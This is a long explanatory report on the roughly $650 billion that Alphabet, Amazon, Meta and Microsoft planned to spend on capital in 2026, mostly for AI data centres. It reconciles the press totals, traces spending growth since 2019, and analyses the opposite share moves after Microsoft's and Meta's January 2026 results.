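# The 2026 AI capital spending plans of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft

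## The four spending plans and how they add up to $650 billion

Four of the biggest American technology companies, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, began 2026 with plans to spend about $650 billion that year on data centres, computer chips and other lasting assets. That was about 60% more than the roughly $410 billion they spent in 2025. Most of the money was for artificial intelligence (AI). To build a leading AI model, a company must link thousands of chips that sell for tens of thousands of dollars each.

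Alphabet, which owns Google, and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, earn their profits mainly from advertising. Amazon is the largest online retailer and, through its division Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest seller of cloud computing, which is computing power that customers rent over the internet. Microsoft sells business software and runs a rival cloud, Azure. Companies that run computing on the largest scale are called hyperscalers, and here the word means these four. According to projections in a Bloomberg article reprinted by Advisor Perspectives, 21 other large American companies would together spend $180 billion in 2026, less than Amazon alone. The 21 include the biggest carmakers, railways and defence contractors, as well as Exxon Mobil, Intel and Walmart.

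The $650 billion is the sum of three company forecasts and an outside estimate for Microsoft, which gave no figure for the calendar year. By the end of October 2026, the total had reached $720–740 billion, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), a quarterly tally of the four companies' spending, and *Four Tech Giants Forecast Up to $740 Billion in 2026 Capital Spending* (EconoTimes, 2026).

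### The financial terms

Capital expenditure, or capex, is money spent on assets that last more than a year. Fortune lists data centres, servers and power systems as the typical items here. A company normally charges running costs, such as wages and electricity bills, against its profit as they arise, but it spreads the price of a server over the years it expects to use the machine. The share charged each year is called depreciation. In 2025 Alphabet had capital expenditure of $91.4 billion but depreciation of only $21.1 billion, up from $15.3 billion in 2024. Most of the cost of a building boom therefore reduces profit years after the company has spent the cash.

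Operating cash flow is the cash a business produces before capital spending. Amazon (2026) reported $139.5 billion of it for 2025. The company spent $131.8 billion on property and equipment and got $3.5 billion back from asset sales and incentives. That left $11.2 billion of free cash flow, down from $38.2 billion in 2024. Amazon's $200 billion spending plan for 2026 was larger than its entire operating cash flow for 2025.

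The companies define free cash flow slightly differently. Microsoft subtracts only the cash it paid for property and equipment from its operating cash flow. Meta also subtracts the principal it repays on finance leases, which are long leases that accountants treat much like purchases. Microsoft therefore reported free cash flow of $5.9 billion for the last three months of 2025, even though its capital expenditure of $37.5 billion, which includes newly leased sites, exceeded its operating cash flow of $35.8 billion.

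Guidance is a company's non-binding public forecast of its results or spending, usually given with its quarterly results. Alphabet's chief financial officer, Anat Ashkenazi, warned when presenting the 2026 plan that equipment supply, component prices and the timing of payments could all change the reported figure.

Alphabet, Amazon and Meta report by calendar year, but Microsoft's fiscal year runs from July to June and is named for the year it ends in. The results Microsoft published in January 2026, for October to December 2025, were therefore for the second quarter of its fiscal 2026. The difference in reporting years causes much of the confusion over the combined total.

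### Who announced what

Meta (2026) announced on 28 January that it planned capital expenditure of $115–135 billion, including principal payments on finance leases, up from $72.2 billion in 2025 on the same definition. Alphabet followed on 4 February with a plan for $175–185 billion, about double its 2025 spending. Amazon announced a plan for about $200 billion on 5 February.

Microsoft reported its results on the same day as Meta but gave much less detail about its future spending. Microsoft (2026) disclosed that it had spent $37.5 billion in the latest quarter, and its chief financial officer, Amy Hood, said only that the next quarter's figure would be lower because of normal variation in construction and the timing of leases. Any figures beyond that were outside estimates. Fitzgerald's table lists Microsoft at "$140+ billion" for January.

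| Company | Date of plan | 2025 spending | Plan for 2026 | Rise, to the middle of the plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 5 February | $131.8 billion | about $200 billion | 52% |
| Alphabet | 4 February | $91.4 billion | $175–185 billion | 97% |
| Meta | 28 January | $72.2 billion | $115–135 billion | 73% |
| Microsoft | none for the calendar year | about $118 billion | above $140 billion (analysts' estimates) | 19% |
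| Total | | about $413 billion | about $630–660 billion | 56% |

Microsoft's 2025 figure in the table is also calculated indirectly. In April 2026 the company forecast capital spending of $190 billion for calendar 2026, which SiliconANGLE (2026) reported as a 61% rise. Dividing $190 billion by 1.61 gives $118 billion for 2025.

The $140 billion figure for Microsoft was conservative. Four quarters at $37.5 billion would come to $150 billion, and The Wealth Advisor put the company's annualised rate in January at close to $150 billion. Just before the April forecast, the average analyst estimate for the calendar year was $152 billion according to Tom's Hardware and $154.6 billion according to SiliconANGLE. With an estimate of that size, the early plans would have totalled roughly $645–675 billion.

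### The sum, and why the printed totals differ

With Microsoft at $140 billion, the low ends of the plans add up to $630 billion (200 + 175 + 115 + 140) and the high ends to $660 billion (200 + 185 + 135 + 140). The midpoint is $645 billion, which rounds to $650 billion.

All three totals appeared in the press within a day or so of Amazon's announcement. Reuters' *Amazon shares slide as $200 billion outlay fans fears over AI returns* (2026) gave "more than $630 billion", as did Fortune. The Financial Times text in The Irish Times' *Big Tech’s ‘breathtaking’ $660bn spending spree reignites AI bubble fears* (2026) gave $660 billion, up from $410 billion in 2025 and $245 billion in 2024. Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech to Spend $650 Billion This Year as AI Race Intensifies* (2026) gave Bloomberg's figure of about $650 billion. These totals closely match the bottom, top and middle of the ranges,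 respectively, but none of the outlets showed its addition, so the connection is an inference. The table's 2025 total of $413 billion also matches the Financial Times' $410 billion after deducting the $3.5 billion that Amazon got back from sales and incentives. All these figures imply an increase of between 50% and just over 60%, and "about 60%" is accurate for the two higher totals.

Some projections for Microsoft were much lower. The Bloomberg article itself cited analysts who expected almost $105 billion, and Otto (2026), writing for the data company S&P Global, gave a projection of $106.9 billion. Both figures cover fiscal 2026, the twelve months to June 2026, so half of that period had already passed when the other companies published their plans for the calendar year.

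The difference in dates cannot explain the whole gap. Microsoft had spent $37.5 billion in one quarter, so a total of $105 billion would have left an average of only $22.5 billion for each of the other three. The likelier explanation is that these projections left out finance leases and counted only cash payments, which were $29.9 billion in that quarter. S&P Global (2026) later reported that Microsoft spent $145.3 billion in the fiscal year, including leases.

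The choice of Microsoft figure changes the growth rate as well as the total. The Decoder's *Big Tech commits at least $610 billion to AI* added $105 billion for Microsoft to the midpoints of the other three plans to reach $610 billion. Its 2025 total of $360 billion also used a low Microsoft figure, $65 billion, and the resulting rise was about 70%. Axios' *The AI investment surge is getting even bigger* (2026) compared Bloomberg's $650 billion with $359 billion for 2025, which would be a rise of 81%. Those two totals are not comparable, because Bloomberg's own 60% growth rate implies a 2025 base of a little over $400 billion. Bloomberg's $650 billion must also include more than $105 billion for Microsoft, since the upper ends of the other three plans plus $105 billion come to only $625 billion.

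### What a data centre contains and what each part costs

A data centre is a large building, or a group of them, filled with racks of servers. The most important component of an AI server is the accelerator, a chip built for AI calculations. Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) are the best known, but there are also Google's TPU, Amazon's Trainium and Microsoft's Maia, which those companies design themselves. The servers also contain ordinary processors (CPUs), memory and storage. Networking equipment connects the servers so that thousands of chips can work on one task, either training, which produces an AI model, or inference, which runs the finished model for users.

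The rest goes to land, the building's shell, electrical equipment and cooling. These parts constrain one another. Microsoft, for example, uses two-storey buildings and liquid cooling at its Fairwater data centres to pack GPUs more densely. It has also connected the Atlanta and Wisconsin sites so that they can work as one system. Amazon's Project Rainier holds more than 500,000 Trainium2 chips, which the AI company Anthropic uses to train its Claude models.

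Ashkenazi said that about 60% of Alphabet's investment in 2025 went to servers and 40% to data centres and networking equipment, and that 2026 would be fairly similar. At $180 billion, the midpoint of Alphabet's 2026 plan, that split would mean about $108 billion for servers and $72 billion for the rest. Fitzgerald records that Alphabet gave a split of 65% to 35% for the third quarter of 2026, but by then it was counting networking equipment with servers, so the increase from 60% does not show that the share for servers alone had grown.

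Microsoft divides its spending by how long the assets last. Roughly two thirds of the $37.5 billion it spent in the December quarter, or about $25 billion, went to what it calls short-lived assets, mainly GPUs and CPUs. The rest went to assets that Microsoft expects to bring in revenue for 15 years or more. Neither Amazon nor Meta gave a comparable breakdown when it announced its plan.

The split matters because servers lose their book value much faster than buildings. Microsoft depreciates its servers over six years, and Alphabet generally does the same with its servers and networking equipment. Alphabet may depreciate a building over 40 years or longer, though some of the equipment inside has a life of only seven. Suppose a company spends $60 billion on servers with a six-year life and $40 billion on buildings with a 40-year life. Its annual depreciation is then $10 billion on the servers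 and $1 billion on the buildings. After six years, the buildings still have most of their book value, but the servers have none and may need to be replaced.

### The part that is not for AI

The $650 billion is the total capital expenditure of four companies with many businesses besides AI, though headlines usually described all of it as AI spending. None of the four gave a separate AI figure when it reported in January or February.

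The difference is largest at Amazon. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, named AI, chips, robotics and low-orbit satellites as the opportunities behind the $200 billion, and the company also builds and maintains warehouses and a delivery network. Futurum Group's *AI Capex 2026* describes most of the plan as data centres and the rest as logistics and other parts of the business. In the third quarter of 2026, by Fitzgerald's count, AWS accounted for $51.1 billion of Amazon's $78.7 billion in spending, or about 65%, although Fitzgerald's text puts the share above 73%. If 65% had applied to the original plan, roughly $70 billion of the $200 billion would have gone outside the cloud division.

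Even within the cloud businesses, AI spending is hard to separate from other spending. AWS, Azure and Google Cloud also store files, host databases and run ordinary company software, and a new building or CPU can be used for either that work or AI. Microsoft's short-lived assets include replacements for servers and networking equipment at the end of their lives. Meta said its increase would support both its AI research group, Meta Superintelligence Labs, and its core advertising business. Alphabet's plan includes spending on Other Bets, its category for businesses such as the driverless-taxi company Waymo.

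AI's share of the growth in spending is easier to see than its share of the total. Amazon's net purchases of property and equipment, which already included warehouses in 2024, rose by $50.7 billion in 2025, and the company attributed the increase primarily to AI.

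## How the four companies' capital spending grew from 2019 to 2025

In the years before the 2026 plans, capital spending grew much faster from 2023 to 2025 than from 2019 to 2023. Alphabet and Meta's combined spending grew about 11% a year from $38.6 billion in 2019 to $59.5 billion in 2023, then about 65% a year to $161.1 billion in 2025. Amazon and Microsoft also raised their spending by more than half in 2025.

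### The yearly figures

The Alphabet and Meta figures below are cash purchases of property and equipment. Alphabet's come from Alphabet (2022) for 2019 to 2021 and from edgar.tools' *Alphabet Inc*, a copy of the company's accounts, for later years. Meta's come from Finspry's *Meta Platforms Cash Flow Statement Analysis* and exclude principal payments on finance leases, so the 2025 figure is $69.7 billion rather than Meta's own figure of $72.2 billion.

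| Year | Alphabet ($ billion) | Change | Share of Alphabet's revenue | Share of its operating cash flow | Meta ($ billion) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 23.5 | | 15% | 43% | 15.1 | |
| 2020 | 22.3 | −5% | 12% | 34% | 15.1 | 0% |
| 2021 | 24.6 | +11% | 10% | 27% | 18.7 | +24% |
| 2022 | 31.5 | +28% | 11% | 34% | 31.4 | +68% |
| 2023 | 32.3 | +2% | 10% | 32% | 27.3 | −13% |
| 2024 | 52.5 | +63% | 15% | 42% | 37.3 | +37% |
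| 2025 | 91.4 | +74% | 23% | 56% | 69.7 | +87% |

Amazon's spending rose from $52.7 billion in 2023 to $83.0 billion in 2024 and $131.8 billion in 2025, according to its annual report (Amazon, 2026). Microsoft's fiscal years don't match calendar years, so its figures need converting to calendar years. The $118 billion for 2025 is calculated from its forecast for calendar 2026.

Microsoft's 2024 figure is an estimate, calculated by subtracting the other three companies' spending from the four-company total. Fitzgerald reported that the four spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or 84% of what they spent in all of 2024. That puts the 2024 total at about $250 billion and Microsoft's share at about $75 billion. The Financial Times' total of $245 billion gives the same estimate for Microsoft if the newspaper deducted the $5.3 billion that Amazon recovered from asset sales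 and incentives. Both totals are rounded, so the estimate could be off by several billion dollars.

The next table compares all four companies. Meta's spending includes lease payments, which the company counted in both its $39.2 billion for 2024 and its figure for 2025. Meta's operating cash flow comes from yennj12's summary of its accounts. The table gives no ratios for Microsoft because both of its spending figures are estimates.

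| Company | 2024 ($ billion) | 2025 ($ billion) | Rise | Share of revenue, 2024 and 2025 | Share of operating cash flow, 2024 and 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 83.0 | 131.8 | 59% | 13%, 18% | 72%, 94% |
| Alphabet | 52.5 | 91.4 | 74% | 15%, 23% | 42%, 56% |
| Meta | 39.2 | 72.2 | 84% | 24%, 36% | 43%, 62% |
| Microsoft | about 75 | about 118 | about 57% | | |
| Total | about 250 | about 413 | about 65% | | |

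According to the Bloomberg article that Advisor Perspectives reprinted, each company's 2026 estimate was near or above its total spending over the previous three years. This is true of Alphabet, which spent $176.2 billion from 2023 to 2025, and of Meta at the top of its range, but not of Amazon, which spent $267.5 billion, a third more than it plans to spend in 2026.

### The pandemic, the pause and the rise from 2024

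Amazon expanded its warehouses fastest during the pandemic. In the shareholder letter attached to Amazon's *Form 8-K* (2022), Jassy wrote that the company had spent 25 years building its fulfilment network, the sites that store, pack and ship orders, and then had to double it in 24 months. Revenue outside AWS had grown 39% in 2020, as people stayed at home and ordered more online. By the end of 2021 Amazon had 410 fulfilment centres and more than 1,000 delivery stations. Jassy put the network's capital cost at more than $100 billion over 15 years.

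Revenue growth at AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, slowed from 37% in 2019 to 30% in 2020, when many customers were cutting costs, and returned to 37% in 2021 as companies hurried to move their computing to the cloud.

Alphabet and Meta had no comparable surge in those two years. Alphabet cut its spending slightly in 2020. In 2021 it raised spending by 11% while its revenue grew 41%, so capital spending fell to its lowest share of revenue in the period.

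By the last quarter of 2022, AWS's growth had dropped to 20%. Amazon also took charges of about $2.7 billion in that quarter, partly for severance pay and partly for property and leases that had lost value. Amazon's capital spending rose only about 4% in 2022, to $63.6 billion, and fell by 17% in 2023, according to its annual reports. Alphabet and Meta were still increasing their spending quickly in 2022, but in 2023 Alphabet's spending barely rose and Meta's fell by 13%.

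Growth in 2024 looks larger than it was at both Meta and Amazon because their spending had fallen in 2023. Meta's spending rose 37% in 2024 but was still only 19% above its 2022 level, and its large increase came in 2025. Amazon's spending rose 57% in 2024, to about 30% above its 2022 level. Alphabet's spending had not fallen in 2023, so none of its 2024 growth was a recovery from a dip.

Alphabet, like Amazon, links the growth to AI. In its annual report for 2025, Alphabet said that AI products take more computing power to develop and run than its older services did.

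### Spending against revenue and cash flow

Capital intensity is a company's capital spending divided by its revenue. Alphabet's was 15% in 2024, about the same as in 2019, although its spending had more than doubled in dollars. In 2025 the ratio rose to 23%.

The plans for 2026 implied another large increase. If each company's revenue grew in 2026 at the same rate as in 2025, capital spending at the midpoints of the February plans would equal about 39% of revenue at Alphabet, 25% at Amazon and 51% at Meta.

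Amazon's ratio of 18% in the table looks low because the company has so much retail revenue. Amazon reports additions to property and equipment separately for AWS, a measure that includes items it has received but not yet paid for. AWS's additions rose from $24.8 billion in 2023, or 27% of its sales, to $96.5 billion in 2025, or 75% of its sales. In the rest of the company, additions were about 8% of sales in 2025.

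Capital spending as a share of operating cash flow is a better measure of whether a company can pay for its plans from its own business. Amazon's capital spending was 62% of its operating cash flow in 2023, and in 2025 it left only 6%, before counting asset sales and incentives. Alphabet had far more cash to spare. In 2021 it spent $50.3 billion on share buybacks, twice its capital spending, and in 2025 it spent $45.7 billion on them, half its capital spending. But the midpoint of Alphabet's first capital spending plan for 2026 was 9% higher than its operating cash flow for 2025. Meta's was 8% higher and Amazon's 43% higher.

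### From warehouses and offices to data centres

At the end of 2023, Amazon's North American retail segment had $93.6 billion of property and equipment after depreciation, and AWS had $72.7 billion. Two years later, the retail segment had $122.0 billion and AWS had $190.1 billion, more than half of the company's total. AWS accounted for 51% of Amazon's additions to property and equipment in 2023, 62% in 2024 and 68% in 2025. These figures only approximate the split between warehouses and computers, because Amazon allocates its servers and networks to segments by use, and the retail business uses some of them.

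Alphabet and Meta had few warehouses, and offices once made up a significant part of their physical assets. Alphabet (2026) divides its capital spending into office facilities and technical infrastructure, which covers servers, network equipment and data centres. It described its 2025 spending as primarily technical infrastructure but did not give the split. Alphabet's property and equipment, after depreciation, grew from $84.7 billion at the end of 2020 to $246.6 billion at the end of 2025. Meta's grew to $176.4 billion, about five times its 2019 figure. In 2025 Meta spent more on capital projects than on research and development for the first time in six years.

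The balances in edgar.tools' *Meta Platforms, Inc. PP&E Disclosure* show where Meta's money went. They give assets at their original cost:

| Meta's assets at cost ($ billion) | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servers and network assets | 68.4 | 98.0 | 43% |
| Buildings | 47.1 | 55.6 | 18% |
| Construction in progress | 26.8 | 50.5 | 88% |
| All property and equipment | 164.7 | 233.7 | 42% |

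Servers and network assets made up 42% of the total in both years. Unfinished projects grew fastest, from 16% to 22% of the total. Much of what Meta had paid for by the end of 2025 was therefore not yet in use, and Meta will start to depreciate those assets only when they are ready for use.

Microsoft's leasing has grown along with its buying. The original cost of the property it held under finance leases rose from $32.2 billion in June 2024 to $53.9 billion in June 2025, according to its balance sheet notes. A series that counts only cash purchases would leave out this growth.

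### How well forecasters did

Analysts underestimated the 2026 plans even days before the companies announced them. Fortune reported that Amazon's $200 billion was well above Wall Street's estimates. Alphabet's range was also higher than analysts had expected. In April, Microsoft forecast $190 billion for the calendar year, 23–25% above the average estimates. By October, it had lowered its forecast to $170 billion, 10–12% above the same estimates.

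The other three companies' first plans were also too low. By Fitzgerald's count, between January and October Amazon raised its figure by 10%, Alphabet raised the midpoint of its range by 11%, and Meta raised its midpoint by 12%.

Extrapolating from the previous year's growth would have come closer. The four companies' spending grew by 65% in 2025, and the same growth in 2026 would have brought it to about $680 billion, more than they planned in February but less than the $720–740 billion they expected in October. This method is less accurate for 2025. Amazon, Alphabet and Meta increased their cash purchases by 54% in 2024, and the same growth in 2025 would have brought them to $266 billion, about 9% less than the $293 billion they spent.

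In July, the data firm FactSet put hyperscalers' capital spending for 2026 near $800 billion, as reported in EconoTimes' *Five Cloud Firms’ Capital-Spending Index Nears 6,800 From Its 2011 Base* (2026). The four companies' own forecasts then totaled $720–745 billion. FactSet included finance leases and customer prepayments and may have counted more companies, so its higher figure does not necessarily mean it was more optimistic than the companies.

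### Beside the railways, the telecom boom and US GDP

According to Bloomberg, the precedents for this spending are the telecommunications bubble of the 1990s and perhaps the railway boom of the 19th century. Bloomberg did not calculate spending in each boom as a share of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything an economy produces in a year. The comparison changes greatly depending on the measure used.

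The $650 billion planned for 2026 is about 2% of US GDP, which is a little over $30 trillion a year. In 2000, near the end of the telecom boom, GDP was roughly $10 trillion, and consumer prices are now about 1.9 times as high as they were then. Around 1880, in the railway age, GDP was only about $10 billion by historians' estimates, and prices are now roughly 30 times as high. The table converts the 2026 plan into equivalent amounts for each period, by share of GDP and by consumer prices. A boom was larger than the plan on a given measure if its investment in one year exceeded the amount shown.

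| Measure | Equivalent in 2000 | Equivalent around 1880 |
|---|---|---|
| Unadjusted dollars | $650 billion | $650 billion |
| Dollars adjusted for consumer prices | about $340 billion | about $20 billion |
| Share of US GDP | about $200 billion | about $200 million |

In unadjusted dollars, the 2026 plan is far larger than any 19th-century project, at about 65 times the entire American output of 1880. After adjusting for prices, it is still twice that output, because the economy has grown so much in real terms. The plan looks smallest as a share of GDP, which is the fairest measure of how much of a country's resources a boom absorbs because only it allows for both higher prices and a bigger economy.

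The 2% figure is imprecise because it compares worldwide spending with American GDP. At the end of 2025, 27% of Amazon's property, equipment and operating leases were outside the United States. If the same share applied to all of the $650 billion, the American part would be about $470 billion, or 1.5% of GDP. The figure would rise again if it included other companies that build data centres, and telecom or railway totals normally do cover a whole industry. The percentage also doesn't measure how much the spending adds to GDP, because statisticians subtract imports, including chips made in Taiwan.

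Fortune compared the plans with the yearly GDP of Sweden and of Israel. The comparison shows how large the plans are but gives little idea of the burden on the much larger American economy. EconoTimes described a chart on which the cumulative capital spending of five companies, these four and the software company Oracle, had risen almost 68-fold since 2011. A cumulative total would keep rising even if yearly spending stayed flat.

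According to Fitzgerald, the four companies have spent just over $2 trillion on capital assets since they were founded. They spent about a quarter of that in the first nine months of 2026, and well over half since the start of 2024.

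## Microsoft and Meta in January 2026

Microsoft and Meta published their results on 28 January 2026, after the American stock market closed. Both beat analysts' forecasts for revenue and profit, and both surprised analysts with the size of their spending. The next day Microsoft's shares fell 10% and Meta's rose 10.4%.

Microsoft lost $357 billion of market value in one day. According to Bloomberg's *Microsoft’s $357 Billion Rout Is Worst Since Deepseek Hit Nvidia* (2026), the only larger one-day loss was Nvidia's $593 billion in 2025, after DeepSeek launched a low-cost AI model. Meta gained about $175 billion, a figure calculated from the closing value of $1.86 trillion in Reuters' *Microsoft plunges, Meta rallies as investors demand AI payoffs* (2026).

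### Microsoft's quarter

Microsoft's revenue for October to December 2025 rose 17% to $81.3 billion, about $1 billion more than analysts had forecast. Earnings per share rose 24% to $4.14, excluding an accounting gain on Microsoft's stake in OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT.

Microsoft's capital spending of $37.5 billion was 66% higher than a year earlier. It also exceeded analysts' average forecast, by 4% or 9% depending on who compiled the average. Osipov, relaying Bloomberg's report, gave an average of $36.2 billion. RTÉ's *Microsoft capital spending jumps, cloud revenue fails to impress* used an average of $34.3 billion from the data firm Visible Alpha.

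The mix of Microsoft's spending changed more than the total. *Microsoft demand backlog doubles to $625 billion thanks to OpenAI* (Gerut, 2026) reported that short-lived assets made up two-thirds of spending, up from roughly half of $34.9 billion in the previous quarter. Spending on short-lived assets therefore rose from about $17 billion to $25 billion, while spending on long-lived assets fell. A GPU can start earning money soon after Microsoft installs it, so investors had some reason to look for the extra spending in Azure's sales.

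Azure's revenue grew 39%, down from 40% in the previous quarter. In constant currency, which removes the effect of exchange rates, growth was 38%, a point above Microsoft's own forecast. Whether it beat analysts' forecasts is less clear:

| Forecast of Azure's growth | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Visible Alpha | 38.8% | 39% |
| Bloomberg, constant currency | 38% | 38% |
| StreetAccount | 39.4% | 39%, or 38% in constant currency |

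Tech Newsday's *Microsoft suffers sharpest one-day stock fall since 2020* (2026) described the 39.4% figure as StreetAccount's consensus and compared it with 39%, a miss of 0.4 points. GeekWire's *Microsoft’s historic plunge* called it Wall Street's "whisper number", an informal target, and compared it with 38%, a miss of 1.4 points. Microsoft did not miss either of the other two forecasts.

For January to March, Microsoft forecast that Azure would grow 37–38% in constant currency. That was above Visible Alpha's consensus of 36.4%, but it still implied that growth would hold steady or slow slightly. The clearest disappointment was the forecast for Windows and devices, which GeekWire put more than $1 billion below what analysts expected, as the PC upgrades that followed the end of Windows 10 slowed. Other businesses made up the difference, so the forecast for total revenue matched the consensus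 almost exactly.

### How Microsoft divides its GPUs

Microsoft had been short of computing capacity for some time. In October 2025, according to Directions on Microsoft (2025), Hood dropped an earlier prediction that the shortage would ease during fiscal 2026 and said, "We know we're behind. We do need to spend." By January, Microsoft expected the shortage to last until at least June.

On the January results call, Keith Weiss of Morgan Stanley told Hood that capital spending was growing faster than investors had expected, and Azure perhaps a little more slowly, and that they doubted the return on the money. Hood answered that Azure's growth does not correspond directly to capital spending, because Azure gets only part of the new equipment.

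In Microsoft's transcript, Hood says the company allocates new GPUs first to the growing use of its own AI assistants, chiefly Microsoft 365 Copilot, which works inside its office software, and GitHub Copilot, which helps programmers write code. Microsoft then gives capacity to its research and product teams, and Azure's customers get the remainder. Hood also lists replacing worn-out servers and networking equipment among the demands on new supply, but doesn't say where it ranks.

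On this account, Microsoft's Azure forecast is an estimate of what it can supply with the chips left over, and customers might buy more if they could. During the quarter, however, Microsoft used its existing equipment more efficiently and moved some capacity to Azure, which helped Azure beat the forecast.

Hood then said that if Microsoft had given Azure all the GPUs that came online in the previous two quarters, Azure's growth "would have been over 40". Satya Nadella, the chief executive, added that Microsoft did not want to maximise just one of its businesses, and that computing power for researchers is a form of research spending.

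The reply shows that dividing Azure's extra revenue by Microsoft's total capital spending understates the return, because some of the equipment serves products whose sales Microsoft reports separately from Azure's, and some serves research that has not yet produced sales. It also gives a plausible reason, other than weaker demand, for a one-point slowdown.

"Over 40" could mean one point more than the actual 39%, or ten points more. (Gerut's article attributes the phrase "well above" 39% to Hood, which is stronger than the wording in the transcript.) Microsoft did not give Azure's revenue in dollars for the quarter, but the segment that contains Azure had revenue of about $25.5 billion a year earlier, so one point of Azure growth was worth at most about $255 million a quarter. Growth of 41% would have added no more than $0.5 billion to the quarter's revenue, and growth of 50% no more than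 $2.8 billion. Microsoft had spent roughly $42 billion on short-lived assets in those two quarters, though some of the chips had been running for only a few weeks and part of the money went to CPUs.

Hood also did not say how much capacity each use receives, so outsiders cannot check whether the favoured uses earn more than Azure would have. Microsoft 365 Copilot had 15 million paid seats, a little over 3% of the 450 million paid seats for the business version of Microsoft 365. At the list price of $30 a month, those seats would bring in $5.4 billion a year, or less if large customers get discounts. Microsoft forecast that its Microsoft 365 business subscriptions would grow 13–14% in constant currency, compared with 14% in the quarter it had just reported, so Copilot was not yet speeding up that business. UBS analysts quoted by GeekWire said their conversations with customers did not suggest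 that Copilot was driving the business's growth.

Some observers doubted that there was a shortage. Jander, in *Inside the AI Questions Behind Microsoft's Stock Selloff*, argued that if GPUs were not going to Azure's AI services, demand for those services had not kept up with investment. That does not follow from Hood's account, in which Azure receives GPUs last and its customers want more capacity than they get. But only Microsoft can see the orders it cannot fill, so in January investors had to take its claim of a shortage largely on trust. Later results supported the claim, as S&P Global reported in August that Azure's growth was accelerating. Growth would be expected to accelerate if new data centres were easing a shortage, although a rise in demand since January could also have contributed.

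Even if the reply is entirely correct, an investor could still object to Microsoft's decision to use the chips elsewhere, which made Azure's growth lower than it might have been.

### Meta's quarter

Meta's revenue rose 24% to $59.9 billion, above the $58.4 billion analysts expected. Costs rose 40%, so operating income (revenue minus running costs, including depreciation) rose only 6%, to $24.7 billion. Operating income was 41% of revenue, down from 48% a year earlier.

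The forecasts moved further from expectations than the results did. Molla, a reporter for Sherwood News, compared them with the consensus:

| Meta's forecast | Range | Consensus | Midpoint against consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue, first quarter of 2026 | $53.5–56.5 billion | $51.3 billion | 7% higher |
| Capital spending, 2026 | $115–135 billion | $110.6 billion | 13% higher |
| Total expenses, 2026 | $162–169 billion | $151 billion | 10% higher |

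The midpoint of Meta's revenue forecast implied growth of about 30%, but part of the acceleration came from a weaker dollar. Susan Li, the chief financial officer, said in Meta's *Fourth Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2026) that exchange rates would add four percentage points to growth, three more than in the previous quarter. Without the currency effect, growth would rise from 23% to about 26%.

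Meta also expected its operating income for 2026 to exceed the $83.3 billion it earned in 2025. An analyst took this to mean that operating income would grow faster than before, but Li clarified that any increase in dollars would meet the target. Even that was demanding, because with expenses of $162–169 billion, Meta would need revenue of more than $245–252 billion, which is growth of 22–26%.

Analysts accepted the forecast and raised their average estimate of Meta's 2026 revenue from $236.7 billion to $250.7 billion (Otto, 2026, *Microsoft and Meta earnings review and outlook*). Their estimate of the year's earnings per share rose by only 0.5%, because Meta's costs would rise by about as much as its revenue. Before the results, the consensus estimates of revenue and expenses implied operating income of about $86 billion. Afterwards, the higher revenue estimate and the midpoint of Meta's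 expense forecast implied about $85 billion. The shares still rose 10%, so buyers were presumably counting on profit in later years, or had feared that the spending would cut profit in 2026.

In the fourth quarter, Meta doubled the number of GPUs that train GEM, a model that helps choose which advertisements people see. It also introduced a new model design that uses longer records of users' activity. Li said the two changes together increased clicks on Facebook advertisements by 3.5% and sales and other responses on Instagram by more than 1%. Because Meta made both changes at once, these figures do not show the effect of the extra GPUs alone. When Eric Sheridan of Goldman Sachs asked how additional computing power translates into advertising results, Li said she had no "extremely precise answer".

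Meta's case for the rest of the spending was vaguer than Microsoft's. When asked about the long-term returns on Meta's AI investment, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg warned that many answers on the call might be "somewhat unfulfilling", because the company was still rebuilding its AI research and had not yet released the resulting models. Meta was also short of computing power, and Li expected the shortage to last through much of 2026.

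Meta's shares rose between 6% and just over 10% in after-hours trading, depending on when reporters checked, and closed the next day at $738.31, up 10.4%.

### Why the shares moved in opposite directions

Reuters attributed the split to growth that investors could already see, saying they would overlook heavy spending if it produced strong growth and punish companies that fell short. John Belton, a portfolio manager at Gabelli Funds, told Reuters that spending like Meta's would normally cause concern, but that the company had forecast a big increase in revenue.

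Azure was growing much faster than Meta, so the explanation works better for the companies as a whole, where Microsoft's total revenue grew 17% and Meta's 24%. It also fits the direction of growth, since Meta forecast an acceleration, while Microsoft forecast total growth of 15–17% and no acceleration at Azure.

The split in the share prices may also reflect how each company's results and forecasts compared with expectations. A share price already reflects what investors expect, so a company can grow quickly and still disappoint them. The midpoint of Meta's revenue forecast was 7% above the consensus, while Microsoft's forecast was in line with the consensus. Spending surprises alone cannot explain the split, because Meta's was larger in percentage terms. The two percentages are not strictly comparable, though, because Meta's spending figure was a forecast for a year and Microsoft's was a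 result for one quarter. Microsoft's shares had also risen strongly before the report, according to *Stock Market Update* (2026) from the news service Briefing.com, and investors may have wanted more than the published forecasts.

Microsoft's reliance on OpenAI seemed to worry investors most, according to GeekWire. Microsoft had disclosed that OpenAI accounted for about 45% of its backlog, the contracted revenue it has yet to earn. Meta, which sells advertising to millions of businesses, has no comparable customer. The percentage was new, but most of the exposure had been known since October, when OpenAI's commitment to buy $250 billion of Azure services became public. Investors had since grown more worried about OpenAI. Google's Gemini 3 model was well received, and OpenAI declared an internal "code red" in December. The disclosure may have mattered mainly because it quantified Microsoft's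 exposure while those worries were growing.

Other software companies' shares also fell that day. ServiceNow, which also sells business software, fell 9.9%, about as much as Microsoft, despite beating its own earnings forecasts. A fund that tracks software companies fell 4.9%. Investors feared that AI would let customers replace some of the software they pay for, a threat that does not apply to Meta's advertising in the same way. Microsoft's results may have pulled other software shares down, so the fund's fall does not measure how much of Microsoft's decline came from the industry.

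One day's share prices are not enough to distinguish between these explanations. Microsoft had slower growth than Meta, a less impressive forecast, a large contract with OpenAI and a software business to defend, and any of these differences could have affected how investors reacted. Isolating the effect of the OpenAI contract would require a company with Microsoft's results and forecasts but no such contract, and none reported that week. Interviews with investors do not isolate it either, because the people who sold Microsoft's shares may have had different reasons, and the price reflects all of them.

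Weiss mentioned that Microsoft's shares were already down before Hood explained how the company divides its GPUs, so her answer cannot have started the decline. Press reports put the after-hours fall at 4% to 6.5%. The rest of the 10% fall came later, when investors had heard the whole call and other software shares were falling too.

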